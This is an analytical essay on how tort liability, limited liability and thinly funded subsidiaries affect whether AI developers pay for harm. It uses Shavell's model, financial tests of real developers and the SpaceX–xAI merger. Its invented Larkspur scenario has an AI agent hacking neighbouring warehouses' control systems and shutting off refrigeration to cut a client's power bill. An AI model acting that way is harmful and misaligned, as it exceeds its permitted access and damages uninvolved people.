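# How AI developers could structure themselves to avoid paying for harm, and which liability rules would hold

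## How liability reaches a company, and where it stops

Tort law lets people sue for money when someone has wrongfully harmed them. It applies to AI developers, the companies that train AI models, much as it applies to carmakers and chemical plants. A court can order a developer to pay damages, but victims can collect only as much as the company's property is worth, and companies have a lot of control over what property they hold. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full the damages a court could order. A developer can run a risky product through a subsidiary with little money of its own, move valuable assets into another company, leave the selling to other firms, or publish the model for anyone to run. All of these arrangements also have ordinary business reasons, such as taxes, outside investment, and wider use of the model, and a developer that adopts one may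 not be thinking about lawsuits.

AI companies are now sued often enough to make liability a practical matter. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted 13 complaints against the company over two days in October 2026, eight from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs. Courts have decided little about general-purpose AI models so far. They will mostly apply older American tort law, which varies by state.

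### One claim, from harm to payment

Larkspur, an invented developer, trains a model and sells access to it. A software firm uses the model to build an agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, and sells the agent to businesses. This makes the software firm a deployer, a company that uses a model or offers it to others in a product. A factory manager tells the agent to cut the factory's electricity bill. The agent breaks into the control systems of nearby cold-storage warehouses and shuts off their refrigeration at peak hours, spoiling $400 million of food and medicine. The warehouse owners, who also own the stock, want compensation.

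Plaintiffs have to decide whom to sue. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* lists the usual candidates: the model maker, the cloud provider, the company that customized and deployed the agent, and the user who gave it the task. Since a judgment binds only the defendants it names, plaintiffs tend to name several. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used a companion chatbot, the defendants included the chatbot company, its two founders, Google and Google's parent, Alphabet, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). Larkspur would face a question that, according to AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability*, was also an issue in *Garcia*: whether a model developer can be liable as a component maker when another company builds its model into a larger system.

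Plaintiffs also treat companies in the same corporate group as separate defendants. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists OpenAI Group PBC, OpenAI Foundation, and two SpaceX companies with nearly identical names. The plaintiff in that suit seeks a court order rather than damages, but in a damages suit the choice of company can determine whether the plaintiff collects any money.

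Then the warehouse owners must show that Larkspur owed them a duty, which doesn't require a contract. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone owes reasonable care to the people whom their activities foreseeably put at risk of physical injury or property damage. The dispute is usually over whether the risk was foreseeable. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known the shooter's plans and owed nobody a warning, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Courts now tend to excuse a product's maker if a third person misused it in an unforeseeable way. Public warnings about misuse, some of them from AI companies themselves, make that defence harder. But *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* also notes that foreseeability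 is a flexible concept, and that some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability even for obviously foreseeable misuse.

Besides duty, a plaintiff must prove breach, meaning that Larkspur did something wrong or sold something defective, and causation, meaning that the wrong or the defect led to the loss. Causation may be the hardest part of many AI cases. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. The warehouse owners can trace the cause more easily if the break-in left logs. They also may not need to explain how the model works internally. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that when a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from the circumstances alone.

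The great majority of viable tort claims settle, and a case that goes to judgment can take years or even decades. But suppose the warehouse owners prove everything and win. They then have a right to be paid out of the defendant's property, such as its bank accounts, equipment, patents and money owed by customers, plus any insurance that covers the loss. If all that falls short of $400 million, the warehouse owners bear the rest.

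### Negligence, strict liability and defective products

The liability standard determines what counts as a breach. Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In an example from Van der Merwe and colleagues, researchers assessing a new model prompt it to write a sophisticated computer worm, which escapes through a hole in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. A court would ask whether the containment was reasonable. If the company had broken a safety statute or ignored an industry standard, the court would treat that as strong evidence of negligence. Compliance normally helps a defendant but does not rule out a finding of negligence.

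If strict liability applied to the worm, the company would have to pay however good its containment had been. The law reserves this rule for a few activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in a populated area, where the danger is large, unusual, and hard to remove by being careful. Training a frontier model could conceivably qualify, but courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and they typically refuse to hold a manufacturer strictly liable on this ground once a dangerous object has left its control. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful.

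Product liability makes sellers liable for harm caused by defective products. It mixes strict rules with ones closer to negligence, and the mix varies by state. The plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI*, one of several suits over deaths that followed conversations with ChatGPT, rely on a strict rule, so they would not have to show that OpenAI was careless. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect.

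Plaintiffs would have to show that ChatGPT is a product, which is unsettled. Lawyers disagree about what *Garcia* decided. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025) reads the ruling as treating the app as a product so long as the defect lies in its design rather than in the ideas or expression it conveys. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the product question stayed open and the case settled before the court reached the merits. Either way, *Garcia* is an early ruling by one trial court and does not bind other courts. OpenAI contests the point wherever it arises. The National Law Review reports that the company's filings in the California proceedings describe ChatGPT as a "software based service", and Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports a similar argument in Florida.

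### Why the claim stops at the company

The warehouse owners' judgment is against Larkspur. Its shareholders may be far richer than the company, but limited liability keeps their money out of reach. Easterbrook and Fischel (1985) explain in *Limited Liability and the Corporation* that someone who pays $100 for stock risks that $100 and no more. Under Delaware's version of the rule, which Glynn (2004) discusses alongside the widely copied Model Business Corporation Act in *Beyond "Unlimiting" Shareholder Liability*, shareholders do not owe the company's debts unless their own conduct makes them liable. An engineer, an executive or a parent company that personally commits a tort is liable for it, but nobody becomes liable merely by owning the company or working there.

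The protection is the same for a pensioner with ten shares and for a parent company that owns every share and helps run the business. The law lets a firm hold assets and make contracts as an entity distinct from its owners and managers (Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire 2006), and each company in a group is therefore a separate debtor. If Larkspur has a sister company that owns data centres, the warehouse owners have no claim on the data centres unless they can also prove a case against the sister company. Courts can make owners pay, which is called veil piercing, but they rarely do.

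Even Larkspur's own property may not go to its victims. In bankruptcy, secured creditors, who are lenders with a claim on specified assets, are paid from those assets before anyone else. Hansmann and Kraakman explain in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that tort victims come after secured creditors and share what remains with the general creditors, in proportion to what each is owed.

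Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose Larkspur has $200 million of property and no insurance when the $400 million judgment arrives. It owes a bank $100 million, secured on that property, and owes suppliers another $100 million, unsecured. The bank takes its $100 million first. The remaining $100 million has to cover $500 million of claims, or 20 cents on the dollar, so the warehouse owners get $80 million. If shareholders had supplied the bank's $100 million instead, the whole $200 million would go toward the same $500 million of claims. The warehouse owners would then get 40 cents on the dollar, or $160 million, from a company of the same size that did the same harm. Hansmann and Kraakman conclude that limited liability, combined with this order of payment, gives companies a reason to borrow more than they otherwise would.

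The usual defence of putting secured lenders first is that it makes credit cheap. Easterbrook and Fischel argue that a lender with good collateral need only monitor the collateral and can leave the rest of the business to others. The suppliers rank no higher than the warehouse owners but, unlike them, could have asked for payment in advance.

Delay can also reduce the money available for compensation. A company may pay its profits out to shareholders, or close, before a slow-developing harm is discovered. Shareholders who receive a dissolved company's assets commonly remain liable for its debts for only three to five years, and only up to the amount they received.

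### The case for limited liability, and what tort victims can say against it

Without the cap, an investor could lose a house over a small shareholding. Easterbrook and Fischel argue that investors would therefore spend more effort watching managers. They would also watch their fellow shareholders, because the richer the others are, the less likely any one investor is to have to pay. They would own shares in a few companies instead of many, since each new holding would add another risk of losing everything. The same share would be worth less to a rich buyer than to a poor one, which would make trading harder and takeovers of badly run firms rarer. All of these effects would raise the cost of capital.

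The cap also changes which projects get funded. Investors who hold small stakes in many firms can tolerate most of them failing, so managers can back ventures that are worth trying on average but quite likely to fail, such as training a new kind of AI model. Much of the value of such a model may go to people who never pay the developer, which is why van der Merwe and colleagues worry that heavy liability could discourage development that does more good than harm. This seems a weak reason for limited liability in particular, because the cap is worth most to the firms whose possible harm is largest relative to their assets, whether or not their models benefit anyone.

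The stronger claim that large-scale industry could not exist without limited liability lacks evidence. Glynn points out that Rhode Island did not limit shareholders' liability for company debts until 1847, and was the country's second-largest textile producer before then. California held shareholders liable in proportion to their stakes until 1931.

The main objection to the cap is that it shifts risk from shareholders to people who never agreed to carry it. A bank can charge more interest to cover the risk, but the warehouse owners had never heard of Larkspur, got nothing for bearing its risks, and had no chance to refuse. Easterbrook and Fischel accept that tort creditors go uncompensated, but argue that companies have reasons to insure anyway. Managers, whose careers depend on one firm, want it to survive a lawsuit, and the insurer will then charge for dangerous behaviour. They admit that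 insurance tends to exclude very large losses and may not be available where many losses could happen together. Some of the AI harms that people worry about most could cause very large losses, and many of them at once.

*Against Limited Liability* (LoPucki 2026) argues that "tort liability is optional" for a company's owners. No generally applicable American law requires a company to hold any minimum capital or buy liability insurance, so owners choose how much of their money a victim can reach. LoPucki lists AI among the technologies that could make the damage worse, and predicts that companies running such projects will be set up so that they can't pay. He offers no data on AI developers to support this prediction. Defenders of limited liability can reply that unpaid tort victims of large companies seem rare. Glynn relays Hansmann and Kraakman's response that victims of a financially shaky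 company have good reason to settle for less than the company is worth, so they can be underpaid without the company ever going bankrupt.

The two camps disagree less about parent companies than this exchange suggests. Making a parent liable for its subsidiary doesn't put any individual's savings at risk, so it would preserve most of the benefits of limited liability that Easterbrook and Fischel describe. They also see limited liability as more dangerous here than elsewhere, because a parent can set up a subsidiary with minimal capital, keep the profits if it does well, and let it fail and start another with the same managers if it does badly. But they don't endorse parent liability across the board because it could distort competition. If a taxi company with many cabs were liable for all of them while a one-cab rival could still escape liability through bankruptcy, the business would shift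 toward one-cab firms, which tend to carry less insurance.

### Not liable, or liable and unable to pay

So the warehouse owners can go unpaid for two reasons. Larkspur may not be liable, either because the court holds someone else responsible or because the owners cannot prove some link between Larkspur and the spoiled stock. Or Larkspur may be liable for the full loss but unable to pay it.

The main effect of using subsidiaries is that the liable company cannot pay. Victims can win against the subsidiary that ran the product, but the wealth belongs to a parent that did not itself commit a tort. Asset transfers have the same effect more simply, because they change what the defendant owns without changing who is at fault.

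Leaving deployment to others mainly helps a developer avoid liability. Larkspur would argue that the software firm chose what the agent could access and how closely to monitor it. If the court agrees and the software firm is small, both problems can occur in the same case, leaving the warehouse owners with a good claim against a company that cannot pay it.

Open-weight release, publishing a model's trained parameters so that others can run and change it, also protects a developer mainly by helping it avoid liability. Someone else may have altered the model, removed its safeguards and run it on rented machines, and the victims may never find out who did. The developer can further argue that the model had left its control, and courts usually stop applying strict liability for dangerous activities at that point.

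A reform can fix one of these problems without fixing the other. Under strict liability, the warehouse owners would not have to prove that Larkspur was careless, but the rule would not add to Larkspur's $200 million. Compulsory insurance would add money, but a liability insurer pays only when its customer is liable, so the owners would still have to prove that Larkspur was liable.

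## Working out whether a developer has enough to lose

Larkspur could not pay a $400 million judgment with $200 million of property. A shortfall like that leaves victims without full compensation. It can also make harm more likely, because a company that will never pay for most of the harm it might cause has less reason to prevent it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gave this idea its standard mathematical form.

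In Shavell's model, a company can spend x on care, and the more it spends, the lower the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm H. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)H, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But a court cannot take more than the company's assets, A. If A is smaller than H, a company that is under strict liability and cares only about average outcomes will minimise x + p(x)A instead. For example, someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 judgment like a $30,000 one. Companies with very few assets take no care, and above that level care rises with assets.

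### A $100 million precaution

Suppose Larkspur has grown and now has $2 billion of assets and no debts. Its model runs agents in so many factories and utilities that one failure could do $20 billion of damage. The chance of such a failure is 2% a year. By spending $100 million a year on closer monitoring, Larkspur could cut the chance to 1%. That would save society 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million a year on average, which is twice what the monitoring costs.

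Larkspur's own saving is much smaller. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $40 million a year without the monitoring (2% of $2 billion) and $20 million with it (1%). It would spend $100 million to save $20 million, so it skips the monitoring. The monitoring would break even if Larkspur had $10 billion, because cutting the risk by one percentage point would then save it $100 million.

Suppose instead that the rule is negligence, and courts would treat the monitoring as reasonable care. If Larkspur monitors its agents and the accident happens anyway, it owes nothing. Monitoring therefore cuts its expected payment from 2% of its assets to zero, rather than to 1% as under strict liability. That doubles the savings from monitoring and halves the threshold, to $5 billion.

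| Larkspur's assets | Yearly saving from the precaution under strict liability | Yearly saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $20 million | $40 million |
| $5 billion | $50 million | $100 million |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $200 million |
| $20 billion | $200 million | $400 million |

So a company with $5 billion to $10 billion would take the precaution under negligence but skip it under strict liability. This is a bit surprising, since strict liability is nominally the tougher rule.

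The figures are calculated as if money spent on care didn't reduce what victims could collect. Shavell made the same simplification and called the effect unimportant. Here, if the $100 million comes out of assets that victims might otherwise have taken, the strict liability threshold falls only from $10 billion to $9.9 billion.

### When courts misjudge care

Negligence has the lower threshold only if courts can reliably tell careful companies from careless ones. If courts misjudge a quarter of each, a careless Larkspur expects to pay 1.5% of its assets a year instead of 2%, and a careful one 0.25% instead of nothing. The precaution then saves Larkspur money only if it has more than $8 billion in assets. If courts are wrong a third of the time, the threshold rises to $10 billion and is no longer lower under negligence. If they are wrong half the time, it is $20 billion.

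Excusing careless companies can raise the threshold further than blaming careful ones. Blaming every careful company would amount to strict liability, so that mistake can't raise the threshold above $10 billion. But if three-quarters of careless companies escaped liability, the threshold would be $20 billion even if no careful company were held liable. Both mistakes seem likely in early AI cases, because courts have few settled standards for how closely a developer should watch its agents.

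Both rules work less well when victims have trouble proving their case. If they could trace only half of these accidents to Larkspur, both thresholds would double, to $20 billion under strict liability and $10 billion under negligence.

### Whether to launch, and whether to insure

Shavell also asks whether the company should run the risky activity at all. Even with monitoring, Larkspur's agents cost society $300 million a year in precautions ($100 million) and expected harm ($200 million), so they are worth running only if they bring in more than that. But under strict liability, a Larkspur with $2 billion in assets expects to pay only $40 million a year without monitoring, so it would launch for a profit of $50 million before liability. Shavell's own example is an electric utility with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

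Negligence doesn't solve this problem even for rich companies. A careful company pays for none of the remaining $200 million in expected harm, so it would launch whenever the agents brought in more than the $100 million cost of monitoring. Negligence gets more companies to take care but does less to stop them from launching products that aren't worth the risk.

Larkspur has little reason to insure against damage it can't pay for. Full cover without monitoring would cost $400 million a year if the insurer charged exactly the expected loss, while going uninsured costs Larkspur $40 million a year on average. Nine-tenths of the premium would cover losses that otherwise fall on other people. Shavell proves that a company concerned only with average outcomes buys no cover in this position. A risk-averse company may buy some, but only if its assets exceed a certain level. In 2005, Shavell returned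 to whether the law should require insurance or minimum assets.

### Trout's test

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines whether real developers have enough to lose. He works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business that would presumably gain from laws making developers buy insurance, though he says it did not fund the research. His finding on this question undercuts the usual argument for such laws. He says it surprised him, because he had argued the opposite in earlier work. He still supports a narrow insurance mandate, mostly for other reasons.

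Trout started from the largest liability that insurers could plausibly cover, rather than from an estimate of how much harm AI might do. The biggest property and casualty policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, run to the low billions of dollars, and a company that combines several might get $20 billion of coverage at most. He then asked which developers could survive an unexpected $20 billion liability, given their finances in mid-2025.

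Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon passed easily. Each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and a market value in the trillions. Trout thought any one of those facts was nearly decisive.

Most of the start-ups looked likely to fail the test. Mistral had annualised revenue of about $30 million and a valuation of about $6 billion, and Cohere had revenue of about $100 million. Anthropic was much bigger, with revenue of about $2 billion and a valuation of about $60 billion, but it too was losing money. These companies mostly owned intangible assets, such as algorithms and brands, which can be hard to sell when a company fails. Much of their value lay in employees, who could leave. Trout thought Anthropic might escape bankruptcy by raising more money, if the disaster didn't scare off investors.

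He was less sure about OpenAI. Investors had valued it at $300 billion in March 2025, but by one estimate it had lost $5 billion the year before, and he doubted that it had $20 billion in cash. He rated xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as safer than its revenue suggested, partly because it controlled a giant supercomputer and partly because Musk was worth about $374 billion. Musk's wealth is a weak reason legally, because limited liability would let him refuse to rescue the company.

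Trout concluded that the start-ups "will likely end up being very judgment-proof or not at all", and that judgment-proofness was not the industry's main distortion. He put more weight on the race for market share, rivals' ability to benefit from safety research they didn't pay for, and overconfident founders. He asked whether Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, and his gut feeling was that they wouldn't.

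That answer is weak evidence against Shavell's model. OpenAI's owners already had $300 billion to lose, so the model also implies that an extra cash reserve would change little. Trout has better evidence for the race, citing reports that companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release.

### The same test in late 2026

Some of these figures went out of date within 18 months. Redoing the test also means separating three amounts that are easy to confuse. The first is market value, which shareholders would lose if the company failed completely, so it is the best rough guide to their incentive to avoid a disaster. The second is cash, which the company could pay at once. The third is the amount victims could seize, which is cash plus any other property that a buyer would want, minus whatever secured lenders can take first.

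Anthropic's cash alone is now enough for it to pass. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, covers its finances up to the end of June. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts its cash and short-term investments at $122 billion, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its cash on hand at $131 billion. On either figure, it could have paid the $20 billion six times over. Only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had more cash, according to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). The share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

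Anthropic's IPO price valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). At that value, it could raise $20 billion by selling new shares worth little more than 1% of the company. If a disaster wiped out nine-tenths of its value, raising the same $20 billion would mean selling shares worth about 13%.

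Apart from its cash, Anthropic has little that victims could seize. Tully found that it spent just $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets in the first half of 2026, because it mostly rents its computing power. It has also signed $630 billion of computing contracts, of which it cannot cancel $441 billion. If a disaster also destroyed its revenue and bankrupted it, suppliers could claim damages for the broken contracts alongside any tort victims. Suppose Anthropic went bankrupt with $200 billion in cash, a $20 billion judgment and all $441 billion still to pay. If the suppliers could rent half of that capacity to someone else, victims would get about 83 cents on the dollar. If they could rent out none of it, victims would get about 43 cents.

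OpenAI is harder to judge because it hasn't published a prospectus. It was reportedly valued at $1.25 trillion in November (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), so its owners clearly have a lot to lose. It is less clear whether the company could find $20 billion quickly. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Stan (2026) in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. In December, Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) reported that the company was having trouble closing a $20 billion funding round, the same amount as in Trout's test. New investors would presumably be even less willing to pay for past harm than for growth.

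*OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) found that OpenAI had no debt in June, so at that point no lender would have been repaid before victims. But OpenAI was spending only $46 million a quarter on equipment and other long-lived assets, which suggests that it would have few machines to sell to compensate victims.

SpaceX now owns the business Trout assessed as xAI. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists $51.3 billion of cash at the end of September and about 13.6 billion shares in mid-October. At the closing price of $147.79 in Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript* (2026), those shares were worth about $2 trillion. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, SpaceX also has a large business outside AI. That makes payment to people harmed by Grok, its AI model, more likely only if they can reach the parent company's assets.

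Alphabet still passes comfortably. It earned $40.6 billion of operating income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), about twice the $20 billion test amount. Its capital spending exceeded the cash from its operations that quarter, but it also raised $41.1 billion by selling shares and debt, according to Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026). A company that can raise that much in a quarter can probably pay $20 billion. But Alphabet has $1.08 trillion of commitments stretching past 2031, according to Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026), and some of the suppliers it owes would compete with victims for its assets if it failed.

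Trout's conclusion therefore looks stronger for the leading developers than it did when he wrote, but it is much less reassuring about small ones. If market value measures what owners stand to lose, Mistral at its mid-2025 valuation would have taken Larkspur's precaution under negligence but not under strict liability. Imbue, a start-up worth about $1 billion, would have skipped it under both. Group accounts can also overstate what a large developer has to lose, because they combine the cash of legally separate companies.

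### What the model leaves out

Trout objects that Shavell's model counts only the money a company has now and ignores its future profits. When those profits are included, the model predicts that companies will be more careful. If Larkspur has $2 billion of assets but its owners would also lose $8 billion of expected future profits in a bankruptcy, they have $10 billion at stake and will pay for the monitoring even under strict liability. Market value is therefore a better measure of a company's incentives than cash. But victims can still collect only from the $2 billion unless someone will buy the rest of the business.

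Reputation also gives a developer reason to be careful, because customers who think a product is dangerous can stop buying it. The warehouse owners aren't customers, so they can't apply that pressure. Trout expects market pressure to do less for outsiders like them, particularly when the danger is a rare disaster that customers hardly think about.

Easterbrook and Fischel expect managers' own stakes in the company to make them cautious, but in a start-up those stakes could have the opposite effect. Managers who believe that a slower launch would let a rival win the market may see the precaution as the bigger threat to the company's survival. Trout thinks falling behind is probably a more vivid danger to many of them than a lawsuit over an unlikely catastrophe.

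The model also assumes that every accident does the same amount of harm, so it leaves out measures that would make an accident less severe. Suppose Larkspur could install a cut-off that limited the damage to $10 billion instead of $20 billion. With $2 billion of assets, it would lose everything either way, so the cut-off would save it nothing. A lack of assets weakens incentives most for containment measures like this, because a company has no financial reason to reduce harm that it already can't pay for.

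### Harms too large for any company

For a big enough catastrophe, every developer is in Larkspur's position. If courts awarded $5 million for each death, a pandemic that killed a million people would produce $5 trillion of claims. That is more than twice SpaceX's market value in October, and more than four times the combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers, which Trout puts at about $1.1 trillion. The developer's share price would probably also collapse just when it needed to sell shares.

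Suppose a $2 billion precaution cut the yearly chance of this pandemic from 0.2% to 0.1%, saving society $5 billion a year. Under strict liability, it would save a developer worth $1.5 trillion at most $1.5 billion, so even a company of that size would skip it. Under negligence, it would save the developer $3 billion and be worth buying, as long as shareholders expected courts to keep working normally after a million deaths. Extinction would leave nobody to sue, and the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed charging developers for such risks beforehand, through punitive damages in smaller accidents that could have gone much worse.

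## Putting risky work in a thinly funded subsidiary

A rich developer can give itself a poor developer's incentives by dividing into several companies. Suppose Larkspur has grown into a group with $30 billion of assets, and its agents could cause the same $20 billion failure. If one company held all the assets, it could pay for the failure in full, and it would buy the $100 million of monitoring under either liability rule. But Larkspur could put the agent business into a subsidiary, Larkspur Agents, with $2 billion of its own, and keep the other $28 billion in the parent, Larkspur Group. Lawyers call it thin capitalization when a company is given little money of its own compared with the harm it could cause. Victims who won a judgment against Larkspur Agents alone would recover 10 cents on the dollar.

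Under strict liability, the split saves shareholders $260 million a year. The undivided company would spend $100 million a year on monitoring and expect to pay $200 million a year in damages, while the divided group would skip the monitoring and expect to pay $40 million. Expected harm would double, from $200 million a year to $400 million, and nine-tenths of it would go uncompensated. Under negligence, the split saves shareholders only $60 million a year, because a careful company would have owed no damages anyway, but that is still enough to make the group skip the monitoring. These figures leave out any future profits that the group would lose along with the subsidiary.

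### Which company does what

The $28 billion is safe only if Larkspur Group commits no tort of its own, so it matters which company does each job.

Selling the agents is the easiest job to move into a subsidiary. Larkspur Agents can sign the customers, run the agents for them and collect the fees, which makes it the obvious defendant if the agents were poorly monitored. It can pay its profits to Larkspur Group as dividends, leaving little cash for victims to recover. Larkspur Group sells shares to investors and holds the money they pay.

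Larkspur Group can also own the model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work, and license them to Larkspur Agents. A group with several products might do this anyway, since each product company can then license the same model. But the arrangement also prevents victims of Larkspur Agents from seizing the weights.

Staffing the subsidiary is harder. An employer usually has to pay for torts its employees commit in the course of their work. If Larkspur Group employs the engineers who decided against the monitoring, victims can sue Larkspur Group over that decision. To avoid this, Larkspur Agents would need its own engineers, with real authority over safety.

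Whichever company trains the model, the structure may fail to protect the group's assets. If Larkspur Group trains it, victims can sue Larkspur Group as the developer. If Larkspur Agents trains it and keeps the weights, Larkspur Agents may own something worth billions and no longer be thinly funded. A contract could require Larkspur Agents to train the model and hand over the weights. But Larkspur Group would then be paying for the training, owning the result and licensing it out, and a court might see little difference between that and developing the model itself. A trucking group can use this structure more easily, because the trucks that cause the accidents may be worth little compared with the rest of its property.

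### A law firm's advice on ring-fencing

Ring-fencing means arranging a corporate group so that one company's creditors cannot reach the others' assets. Andrew Dietderich, a restructuring lawyer, explains how to do it in *Protecting the Group from Subsidiary Risk*, a June 2026 memo from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which advises defendants in this kind of dispute. He has product liability and environmental lawsuits in mind rather than AI.

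He claims that most listed companies ignore ring-fencing, which he considers their best defence, because they rely on litigators who know too little about bankruptcy. He gives no figures, and his firm sells the reviews he recommends. But if big companies have neglected ring-fencing for lack of expertise, rather than because it doesn't work, their record is a poor guide to whether AI developers will use it.

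Lawyers can review whether a parent would owe any of its subsidiary's debts if the subsidiary went bankrupt. They start with a conversation and an eight- to ten-page list of questions. They go through the contracts between the companies, shared intellectual property, past loans and dividends, tax arrangements, pensions, insurance and the duties of the subsidiary's directors. They also look for claims that creditors could bring directly against the parent, such as a claim that it helped the subsidiary advertise deceptively. Dietderich thinks the formalities that keep companies legally distinct rarely matter in modern bankruptcies, because creditors have dozens of better ways to make a parent pay than veil piercing.

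He often finds that parents undercharge their subsidiaries for services and intellectual property. If a fair fee for Larkspur's weights were $250 million a year and Larkspur Agents paid only $50 million, the subsidiary would keep an extra $200 million a year that victims could reach. Charging the fair fee would put that money, $1 billion over five years, out of their reach.

Dietderich also finds it curious that so many parents lend to troubled subsidiaries without taking security. In one product liability case, his client had financed three years of operations and legal defence with hundreds of millions of dollars in secured loans. The company's lawyers opened the settlement talks by explaining that those loans ranked ahead of the plaintiffs' claims. If Larkspur Group had supplied $1.5 billion of its subsidiary's $2 billion as a secured loan, victims would share the remaining $500 million,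 or 2.5 cents per dollar claimed.

These changes work better if a company makes them early. Courts can undo some of them if the subsidiary was already insolvent or became insolvent soon afterwards, and others become safe only once the deadline for challenging them has passed. Some also depend on a long history of regular dealings between the two companies. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, a solvent subsidiary's managers owe their duties only to the parent, so they can agree to terms that favour the parent. A developer that hasn't yet caused a disaster is therefore in a good position to ring-fence, and the changes would look routine.

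According to the memo, the subsidiary needs a legitimate business purpose, real commercial dealings with its parent, and enough capital at the start for the litigation and other risks that its owners expect at that time. It is hard to say whether $2 billion would be enough for Larkspur Agents, because it would cover five years of average losses without monitoring but only a tenth of the $20 billion loss that is the main concern.

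The test also applies to the subsidiary's funding when the business began, and Dietderich describes no duty to add money later. A subsidiary that had sensible funding when it launched a chatbot could be running agents in power plants three years later, and it would be thinly funded for that work even though no one had taken money out.

Courts would rarely test any of this. Dietderich describes ring-fencing as an option to walk away, which gives the parent more leverage in settlement talks. Larkspur's victims could expect at most $2 billion from a bankrupt subsidiary, so they might accept $3 billion from a parent that wanted to keep the business going. Even without a bankruptcy, they would then recover only 15 cents on the dollar.

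### SpaceX and xAI

At the start of 2026, Elon Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI, which made the Grok chatbot and owned the social network X. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) says xAI had billions of dollars of debt and little revenue compared with SpaceX. In February, SpaceX bought xAI in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion.

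SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026) combined xAI's holding company with subsidiaries of SpaceX rather than with SpaceX itself, a structure lawyers call a triangular merger. A temporary SpaceX subsidiary first merged into xAI's holding company, which became a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX. The holding company then merged into a second new SpaceX subsidiary, a Nevada limited liability company (LLC) that was to take the name X.AI Holdings LLC.

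Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* cites people familiar with the deal, who said that xAI kept its own debts and legal liabilities as a subsidiary of SpaceX. This helped insulate SpaceX from investigations and lawsuits over X and Grok. Gary Simon, a corporate lawyer, told Reuters that insulating the owner is a key reason to buy a business this way. He was talking about acquisitions in general, and neither company responded to Reuters, so the article is better evidence of what the structure does than of what Musk intended.

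The structure also prevented xAI's bondholders from demanding repayment over a change of control. xAI had inherited $12 billion of debt from X and had since taken on at least $5 billion more. An analyst thought SpaceX might have avoided repayment anyway, because Musk controlled both companies.

The merger's structure let xAI's shareholders put off paying tax until they sold their new SpaceX shares. The merger agreement states the tax purpose. TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* calls this kind of two-step merger well established and explains that it lets the buyer ignore the new LLC for tax purposes while keeping limited liability. A tax planner might well have chosen the same form even if xAI had faced no lawsuits.

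Berg (2026), in *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*, reported that Sullivan & Cromwell advised xAI on the merger. The firm published its ring-fencing memo four months later, but its role in the merger doesn't show that ring-fencing was the aim.

In May, Musk wrote that "xAI will be dissolved as a separate company" and that its products would come from SpaceX (Republic World, *Musk Says xAI Will Be Dissolved as Separate Company*). If SpaceX had merged xAI into itself, it would also have taken on xAI's liabilities. Publicly, a series of name changes followed. xAI became SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In October, Musk said it would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*).

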